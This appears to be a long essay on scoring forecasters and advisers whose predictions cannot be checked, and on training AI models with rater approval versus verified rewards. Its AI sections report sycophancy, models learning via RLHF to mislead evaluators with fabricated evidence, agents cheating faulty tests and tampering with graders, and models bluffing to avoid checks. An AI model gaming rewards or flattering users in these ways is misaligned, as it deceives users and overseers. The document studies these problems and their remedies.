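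The adviser also has a reason to predict the early sign instead of the outcome. If investment usually falls in the first year of even a successful reform, and her audience treats the fall as failure, she protects her reputation by advising against good reforms. Early signs are more useful when they are steps towards the event. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest that, for example, small naval clashes in the South China Sea could warn of a larger war, and forecasters can predict such clashes accurately months ahead.

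### Scoring forecasters against one another

Other people's forecasts can also stand in for the missing outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two separate groups and paying each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and report its best guess, she should do the same.

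But other expectations can also sustain themselves. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. Only the careful answer remains an equilibrium if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the work and everyone believes that careful people will reach the same figure.

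Karger, Monrad and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster with evidence about the true figure θ chooses her forecast f to keep down

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²

where f̄ is the other forecasters' average, α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. In their model she does best to report exactly what her evidence suggests. But they assume that nobody has any prior idea of the answer, which is one of the special cases in which Ottaviani and Sørensen's advisers are honest too.

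With a common view, the pull towards it returns. Take the forecaster whose evidence points to 4 percent growth when everyone expects 2, and who gives the two equal weight, so that her honest forecast is 3. She knows that the others also start from 2 percent and have not seen her evidence. In equilibrium each forecaster moves from the common view towards her own evidence by a fraction

α / (2α + π)

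of the distance. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she forecasts 2.67 percent. If the prize matters five times as much, she forecasts 2.29, and if only the prize matters she forecasts 2. Larger prizes encourage effort in the original model, but here they also make forecasters repeat what everyone already thinks.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other group has missed it. They recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent. Such groups protect evidence that others are likely to find, but not evidence that only one person could have.

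A study tested the method on questions about the weather, share prices, COVID-19 and other subjects whose answers would be known within a month. Of 1,284 participants, some competed for prizes based on the outcomes, some competed for prizes based on superforecasters' answers, and the rest were entered in a random prize draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which covered participants' whole range of predictions, those judged by outcomes did slightly better.

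However, the superforecasters whose answers served as the standard were competing on accuracy, so the outcomes still gave the participants an indirect incentive to be accurate. When a question will never resolve, no outcome can provide that incentive. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 sets of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their estimates converged, but the method rewards convergence whether or not the estimates are right.

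### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Output agreement, the simplest form of peer prediction, is one of two older methods that also score people against one another. It pays two people more the closer their answers are. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a theoretical result that in equilibrium people reveal only what they know in common, so private evidence stays hidden.

A more elaborate form pays an adviser for how well her report predicts a colleague's. Suppose two reporters investigate the governor separately, the governor's chance of innocence is again 60 percent, and each reporter's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. If one reporter finds evidence of innocence, there is a 61 percent chance that the other will too. If she finds evidence of guilt, there is a 46 percent chance that the other will find evidence of innocence. The employer therefore treats her report as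 a forecast of 61 or 46 percent and charges her the forecast's Brier loss once the other reporter has reported.

If her colleague is honest, she should be honest too, because lying would enter the wrong forecast. When both are honest, their average loss is about 0.24. But if both always report innocence, each loses only 0.15, and neither gains by changing her answer. If both always report guilt, each loses 0.21. They therefore do best by agreeing on the answer everyone expects. The employer could reduce this temptation by subtracting the rate at which they agree on unrelated questions, so that someone who always gives the same answer gains nothing.

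The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. Respondents receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

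Suppose a large crowd of reporters investigates the governor and she is guilty. About 70 percent of them find evidence of guilt. Those reporters predict that 54 percent of the crowd will answer "guilty", and the rest predict 39 percent, so the average prediction is about 49 percent. An answer of "guilty" then scores about 0.35 and an answer of "innocent" about −0.51. A reporter with evidence of guilt can't be sure the governor is guilty, but she expects "guilty" to be a more common answer than her colleagues predict on average, so she expects to score higher by answering honestly.

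This method comes closest to reversing the incentive to pander, since it can reward an answer that few people expected. Karger, Monrad and colleagues mention a study in which it improved honesty in online surveys. But it relies on respondents who start from the same prior and expect one another to be honest. If they all expect the crowd to give the safe answer, they will predict that, and an honest answer may not be more common than predicted. The method also tests only whether people say what they believe, so it won't catch a mistake that the whole crowd sincerely shares. Nor does it help an adviser whose evidence is unlike anyone else's, because the others' answers cannot confirm what only she knows.

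### Questions of value

Advice often combines a forecast with a value judgement, and the forecast is easier to check when the two are separated. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers propose that forecasters estimate risks and policy makers decide how much risk justifies an alarm. On their rough figures, superforecasters could catch 84 percent of real threats if they also raised the alarm over half of the harmless cases. With a stricter standard, they would catch only half of the real threats but raise the alarm over just 16 percent of the harmless cases. To catch the same shares of real threats, ordinary forecasters would have to raise the alarm over 67 and 31 percent of the harmless cases, respectively.

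A tournament can identify forecasters who offer the better set of choices, but not which choice to make, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a pandemic than to close schools unnecessarily. The doctor can give the minister a probability that closing schools will save a certain number of lives, and someone may eventually be able to score it. If the minister also asks whether those lives justify the harm to the children, a truth serum might encourage the doctor to say what she sincerely thinks, but a sincere answer can still be wrong.

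## Training AI on verified outcomes instead of rater approval

An AI model that answers questions is an adviser, and its developer can grade its advice during training by asking people which answers they prefer (rater approval) or by checking which answers are right (a verified-outcome reward). Many developers combine the two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists both correctness and whether users like an answer among the signals the company weighs.

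### How approval turns into behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next and has three steps.

First, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Second, the developer fits a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score r, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices:

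chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A 73 percent of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β discourages large departures from the language model's earlier behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, it would multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

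This can turn a slight preference among raters into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and before training the model agrees with her 30 percent of the time and corrects her otherwise. Raters prefer the agreeable answer in 60 percent of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, and the model then agrees 96 percent of the time. If 55 percent of raters had preferred the correction instead, the model would agree only about 5 percent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses this process and defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it.

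### A rater as an unchecked reader

The reward depends on what the rater believes when she compares the answers. If she mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, she marks it down, and nothing she learns later changes the mark. Her position is like that of a newspaper reader who will never learn whether the governor took a bribe. Her judgement may still be reasonable, as the cold-fusion readers' judgement was.

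The comparison with editors does not hold for motive. Editors shade a story because they expect to gain standing, but a model can pander without wanting a reputation or anything else. Training strengthens whatever raters approved, so if they approved agreeable answers, the model will give more of them, even if nothing inside it represents what raters think of it.

Two other differences make the problem worse for AI. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers allow for pandering, which kept the unchecked newspapers in the cold-fusion example from suppressing more than about a third of their surprising evidence. If raters instead take each answer at face value, the AI model's agreement can rise to 96 percent. A newspaper also prints the same story for everyone, so readers with opposing beliefs can keep it honest, whereas a chatbot answers each user separately, and her message may reveal what she already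 thinks.

### Evidence that raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned an answer without giving a reason, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

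"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether raters had encouraged pandering. The paper used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with favouring agreement only when the user is wrong.

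Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. The researchers also told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent when the selection was made by an ideal judge that always ranked truthful answers higher.

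The study's other results were mixed. Using the same reward model to choose among up to 32 ordinary answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval could rise without the answers improving. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness.

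| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of task-specific ratings | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. The programming reward was an automatic check, which Wen and colleagues deliberately made weak to imitate evaluators who tried only two or three simple tests.

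A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

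Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI trusted the trial. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked.

### How sycophantic models were in 2026

According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Later events rarely show whether advice on these two subjects was right, so the pattern is consistent with the view that checking advice against outcomes reduces sycophancy. But other differences between subjects could also explain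 the higher rates. For example, users may push back more often when they discuss their own relationships.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied how sycophancy affects people's choices. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included investing and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot raised 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected people to move further apart.

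Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, as rational readers do with a slanted newspaper. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did less to bring people together, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time. These results suggest that users don't always reward more flattery, but people who allow for it still lose some of the information an honest answer would give them.

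Rater approval is only one source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even base models, which had not been trained on human preferences, shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt contained one, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

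Later training made models more likely to give in during conversation. When a user questioned a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it. The fully trained versions abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their highest-confidence ones. In the Tülu 3 models, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training then reduced it.

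Yao and colleagues also show why simply counting changed answers can mislead. Later training usually makes a model more confident in its first answer. The model may then change that answer less often when a prompt contains a wrong suggestion, even if it gives the suggestion as much weight as before.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

A verified-outcome reward replaces the rater's opinion with the result of a check. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, describe before modifying it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one and gives it a reward. The method then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far it did better or worse than the rest of the group:

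advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far a single update can change the model.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would rise to about +2.65. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, the rewards would be identical and the group would provide no training signal.

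If the six wrong answers all agree with a mistake in the user's question, a check against the truth gives the two correct answers +1.73 each. A rater who shares the user's mistake would approve the six wrong answers instead, giving them +0.58 each and the correct answers −1.73. Developers can use the same algorithm with either source of reward, so the risk of pandering depends on whether the score is based on the truth or on someone's belief about it.

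The available checks vary in speed and in how much they prove.

| Check | Usual wait | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Seconds or minutes | The theorem is true as the proof-checking program states it |
| Tests of a program | Seconds or minutes | The program works on the cases tested |
| Answer key | Almost none | The final answer matches the key, though the reasoning may be faulty |
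| Resolved forecast | Days to years | The event happened or did not, but not how likely it was beforehand |

Verifying a formal proof comes closest to the certain, immediate check in the economic models. Resolved forecasts cover far more of the questions people ask advisers, but a single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality.

### Asking for approval after the outcome

A developer can also keep human judgement but have raters wait until they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI shopping assistants. A customer had to ask the assistant which of three products had a feature they wanted, such as 8K resolution in a television. A larger AI model played the customer and compared the assistant's conversations. For some assistants it did this straight after the conversations, and for others only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether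 the purchased television had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues measured the customer's real benefit separately from the ratings. A customer scored 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for buying a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The assistant that learned from immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71, so at least 71 percent of them must have bought something unsuitable. Learning from ratings given after the outcome lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the average benefit to 0.18.

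They then tested two of the trained assistants with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Judging by the first row alone, the assistants seem about equally good. The delay worked because it kept the assistant's optimistic claims from influencing the rater's estimate of how the purchase would turn out. The simulation did not have to be very accurate, since the average benefit was still 0.12 when the small model being trained simulated the outcomes itself.

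In the human study, only people who bought a product learned whether it suited them, a gap that Camara and Dupuis's work on start-up advice would predict. An assistant trained on such ratings could avoid some bad ratings by discouraging purchases, including good ones.

### Training on events that have happened

Turtel and colleagues removed the rater. They trained a fairly small, 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on real events. For each question, the model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier loss. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, since repetition would have let it memorise the outcomes. A further experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

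The table compares forecasts on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 8.9 points |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 points |
| The trained model, averaging seven forecasts | 0.190 | 6.2 points |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 points |

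The trained model beat o1, a much larger model that was then among the most capable, but not the market.

The standard version of GRPO made forecasts overconfident, even though the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and the model produces one forecast of 90 percent and one of 100 percent. The 100 percent forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it does not. The 90 percent forecast therefore scores better on average, but dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into an advantage of +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the other. The 100 percent forecast scores better nine times in ten, so training favours it.

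A single prize in a forecasting contest creates the same distortion. In one version trained with standard GRPO, 39 percent of forecasts were within ten points of 0 or 100. Without the division, the share was 8 percent, but some of the model's answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers when they trained on the larger set of questions.

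Several projects extended the method. *Future-as-Label* (2026) presents it as a general way to apply verified rewards to delayed outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and rewards them once the events resolve. Its developers report that forecasts improved over time. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) lets the model search for its own evidence and uses 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions for training and 265 for testing.

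A model that can search might find the result instead of predicting it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoided this risk by using only questions that were still open when the model made its forecasts. The questions written for the paper resolved within three to seven days. Such short waits make training practical, but they exclude the effects of tax reforms and other slow outcomes, which are the hardest to check.

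### Does this training reduce sycophancy?

A model that forecasts better may still agree with a user's mistaken belief. Turtel and colleagues gave their model questions and headlines, but no user opinion that it could agree with. Only a few studies bear directly on sycophancy, and their results are mixed.

In the clearest comparison, Wen and colleagues repeated their training with rewards for correctness. They rewarded an answer to a question only if it was right, and a program only if it passed every available test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. Only the reward had changed, so this is good evidence that the earlier models had learned to mislead because of flawed rewards. The experiment measured persuasion, though, and did not test whether the models would agree with a mistaken user.

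Liang and colleagues measured sycophancy by testing how much a model's answers change with the user's stated preferences. The score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on delayed ones. Training on delayed ratings reduced sycophancy, but only slightly.

Open models provide another kind of evidence because their developers release versions from each stage of training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 learn first from example answers, then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally from verified rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in a small OLMo 3 model more than doubled during the preference stage and persisted through the verified-reward stage.

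*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's score on one measure of sycophancy rose by 11.7 percentage points during training on verified rewards, compared with 8.0 points during training on example answers and 2.2 points during preference training. Across the models and measures in the study, though, learning from example answers generally caused the largest increase. Yao and colleagues also found that the final version of Tülu 3, which had been through all three stages, gave in to an objection more often than its base model.

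The two studies of OLMo 3 disagree about the preference stage, partly because they measure different behaviour. That stage also relied less on human approval than its name suggests. For almost half of the pairs, the developers labelled a large model's answer as preferred over a much smaller model's without anyone judging either. Training only on these pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that an AI judge had compared. A model can therefore become more agreeable even when no rater has rewarded agreement.

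A verified reward affects only the behaviour that its questions test. If none of the mathematics problems in the final stage includes a user's mistaken suggestion, a model that always agrees with users can receive as much reward as one that corrects their mistakes. This could explain why agreement persists after the final stage, but not why it rose by 11.7 points on one measure. Comparing successive stages also cannot isolate the effect of the reward, because the questions change too. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, including some from mistaken users, and reward one for approval and the other for matching an answer key. Even if the answer key reduced agreement with mistaken users, the test would not show whether the improvement carried over to questions that nobody can check.

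### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

Verified rewards can also teach a model to hide its uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing hard exam questions. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and admitting ignorance scores 0, so the best strategy is always to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds this kind of grading in many of the most widely cited tests of AI models.

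When only correct answers earn reward, GRPO can train a model to guess rather than admit ignorance. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one lucky guess, five wrong guesses and two admissions of ignorance. The lucky guess has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven answers each have −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as guessing wrong.

One remedy is to deduct points for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. If it loses 3 points, that threshold rises to 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding separate tests for false claims would leave the reward for guessing in place.

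### Adding a score for calibration

Instead of forcing a model to choose between answering and declining, a developer can ask for an answer together with the probability that it is right. Damani and colleagues take this approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the probability the model states. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second is the Brier loss on the stated probability. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.09 if it states 30 percent and −0.40 if it states 100 percent. It therefore does best to give the answer and report that it is probably wrong.

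The reward for correctness is still needed because, with the Brier loss alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a probability of zero. With both terms, an honest forecast earns p² on average, where p is the chance that the answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the developer replaced the Brier loss with the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 30 percent chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero would earn 0. Training would therefore favor the wrong answer.

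*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that adding a Brier score to a correctness reward improves both accuracy and calibration in practice. But a training algorithm that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation can still encourage overconfidence, as it did in the forecasting experiments.

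## What verified rewards leave unsolved in AI

A developer who rewards a model for writing programs that pass ten tests may get a program that solves the problem, or one that recognises the ten inputs and prints the expected answers. Writing the second kind of program is reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward without doing what the developer meant to reward. *Countdown-Code* measures reward hacking in a small environment where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that marks its answer. Researchers can then compare how often the tests pass with how often the mathematics is right.

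Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that looking for cheats and rejecting them gives less protection than one might expect. He gave AI agents, which are models that use tools and act with little supervision, programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code to fit the test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

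Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the team's record went on to cheat themselves. Approval cannot explain this, since nearly all of them saw a cheat marked as rejected. More likely, the record showed them how to cheat, because it included a program that passed the faulty test, which honest programs always failed.

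These models were not learning from rewards during the experiment, so it shows how cheating spreads through imitation, not what models would learn from training. The spread is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Early warnings also helped. When a cheat was unmarked in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many cheats from being recorded as successes, though hidden tests can also be incomplete.

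### Proofs and understanding

A model cannot pass a formal proof check by memorising test cases, and AI agents have now solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. But some mathematicians think the check measures the wrong thing. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

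They argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, understanding won't keep pace with the number of solved problems. That number would then be a poor proxy for understanding, which is the goal, even though nobody has cheated and the theorems are true.

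Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and it may take a "village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. Both sides expect people to interpret the results, but they disagree about whether the present pace leaves them enough time to do so. Checking proofs cannot settle this disagreement.

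### Training on a wrong answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished physics research calculations supplied by experts. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. It had at first appeared to fail several more, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in each of these cases.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to audit six existing collections of problems. In the three drawn from public sources, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to a faulty question, key or marking program. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key listed √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In these three collections, the physicists checked only questions that a strong model had failed on every attempt, where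 faults are most likely, so the figure is weak evidence about the keys as a whole.

If an answer key is wrong, testing a model against it underrates the model, but training on it changes how the model answers. The training rewards answers that repeat the key's errors and penalises correct ones, just as a rater who shares a user's mistake would. The model learns to say what whoever wrote the key believed, even when its own calculation usually gives the right answer, and the effect is the same as pandering to that person.

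If the answer key is wrong and the model never produces the key's answer, all its attempts score zero and it learns nothing from the question. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such keys "inactive" and wrong keys that the model can reproduce "active" in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* A random misprint therefore mostly wastes training effort, while a common misconception does harm because the model can produce it and be rewarded for it.

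In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only wrong answer keys, taken from the model's own earlier mistakes. Its accuracy was 8 to 10 percent lower than after training on correct keys. When only one key in ten was wrong, the loss was about 1.5 percent. Earlier studies suggesting that models learn almost as well from wrong answers relied on data in which at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 exercises in writing database queries, and models trained on the original versions were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

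Yang and colleagues propose replacing a suspect key with the model's most frequent answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more common during training. This can work because what a model learns from correct keys carries over to questions with wrong ones. With inactive errors in half the keys, the method raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 36.1 to 44.9. But the theory behind it assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. If the model and the key share a misconception, the method won't correct it. Experts who recheck only the questions where a strong model disagrees with the key will miss the same errors.

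### Written criteria and model judges

Someone deciding whether to leave her job to care for a parent cannot look up the answer, and a developer cannot wait years to see how her decision turns out. The same is true of much advice on policy, ethics and long-term plans. Developers have tried to extend training to open-ended questions with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a second model applies to each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine or science, based on a reference answer. The reward is then

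total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for the carer's question might give 3 points for discussing her lost pension contributions, 2 for discussing part-time work and 1 for making no false claims about benefits. A long answer that covers pensions and part-time work but invents a carer's allowance would score 5 out of 6. A short, accurate answer that covers only pensions would score 4, so training would favour the answer with the invented allowance.

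Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same pattern when they trained a small model on medical questions. The judge that set the rewards agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92 percent of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to errors and other things it should avoid.

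A weak judge made the problem worse. Late in training, the panel unanimously rejected 65 percent of the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, up from 39 percent near the start. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

Rubrics bring back part of the problem with rater approval, because the model has to satisfy the rubric's author as well as the judge. A judge who has to say whether an answer mentions pensions has less room to reward flattery than a rater who picks the answer she likes. But the criteria still record what someone thought a good answer would contain, and what later happens to the carer won't correct them.

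There is a good case for using rubrics alongside verified rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verified rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors and updating the criteria during training, but they did not test either change.

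Another approach uses neither answer keys nor grading criteria. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian truth serum, which compares people's answers with one another, to groups of answers from a single model. On one dataset, sycophancy fell from 23 percent to 4 percent, and accuracy when the prompt included a user's statement rose from 80 percent to 93 percent. Only the versions that gave rarer answers a larger reward worked. Rewarding the model's predictions alone did nearly as well, so the researchers cannot fully explain the result. They have not yet tested the method on open-ended advice.

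### Whether honesty carries over

People who expect broad gains from verified rewards hope that a model trained to be accurate on questions with known answers will also be honest on questions without them. The evidence on this is mostly indirect. The closest experiment concerns questions that have one answer that can be checked and another that cannot.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a program was correct. A model that says a program has a bug can prove it with an input on which the program fails. No set of tests can prove that a program has no bugs, so a model that says "correct" avoids the check, much as an adviser does when she talks an investor out of a start-up. The researchers paid b points for "correct" without checking it, and r points for a bug report whose example worked. If the model's examples work with probability p, reporting a bug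 earns pr on average, so honesty should pay when

pr > b

One of their models found a working example 73.5 percent of the time. If a verdict of "correct" earns 1 point, a proven bug must therefore earn more than about 1.36. Across seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended in near-constant bluffing, but in most settings, runs far enough below it did. Too large a reward for bugs also backfired. At about three times the threshold, two models called roughly half of all correct programs faulty.

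This shows that rewarding proof on one side does not by itself keep a model honest on the other. Bottman and Oblomkov can restore honesty by adjusting the rewards, but they need to know which programs have bugs to check whether the adjustment worked. For most ethical or long-term advice, nobody knows which answers are wrong.

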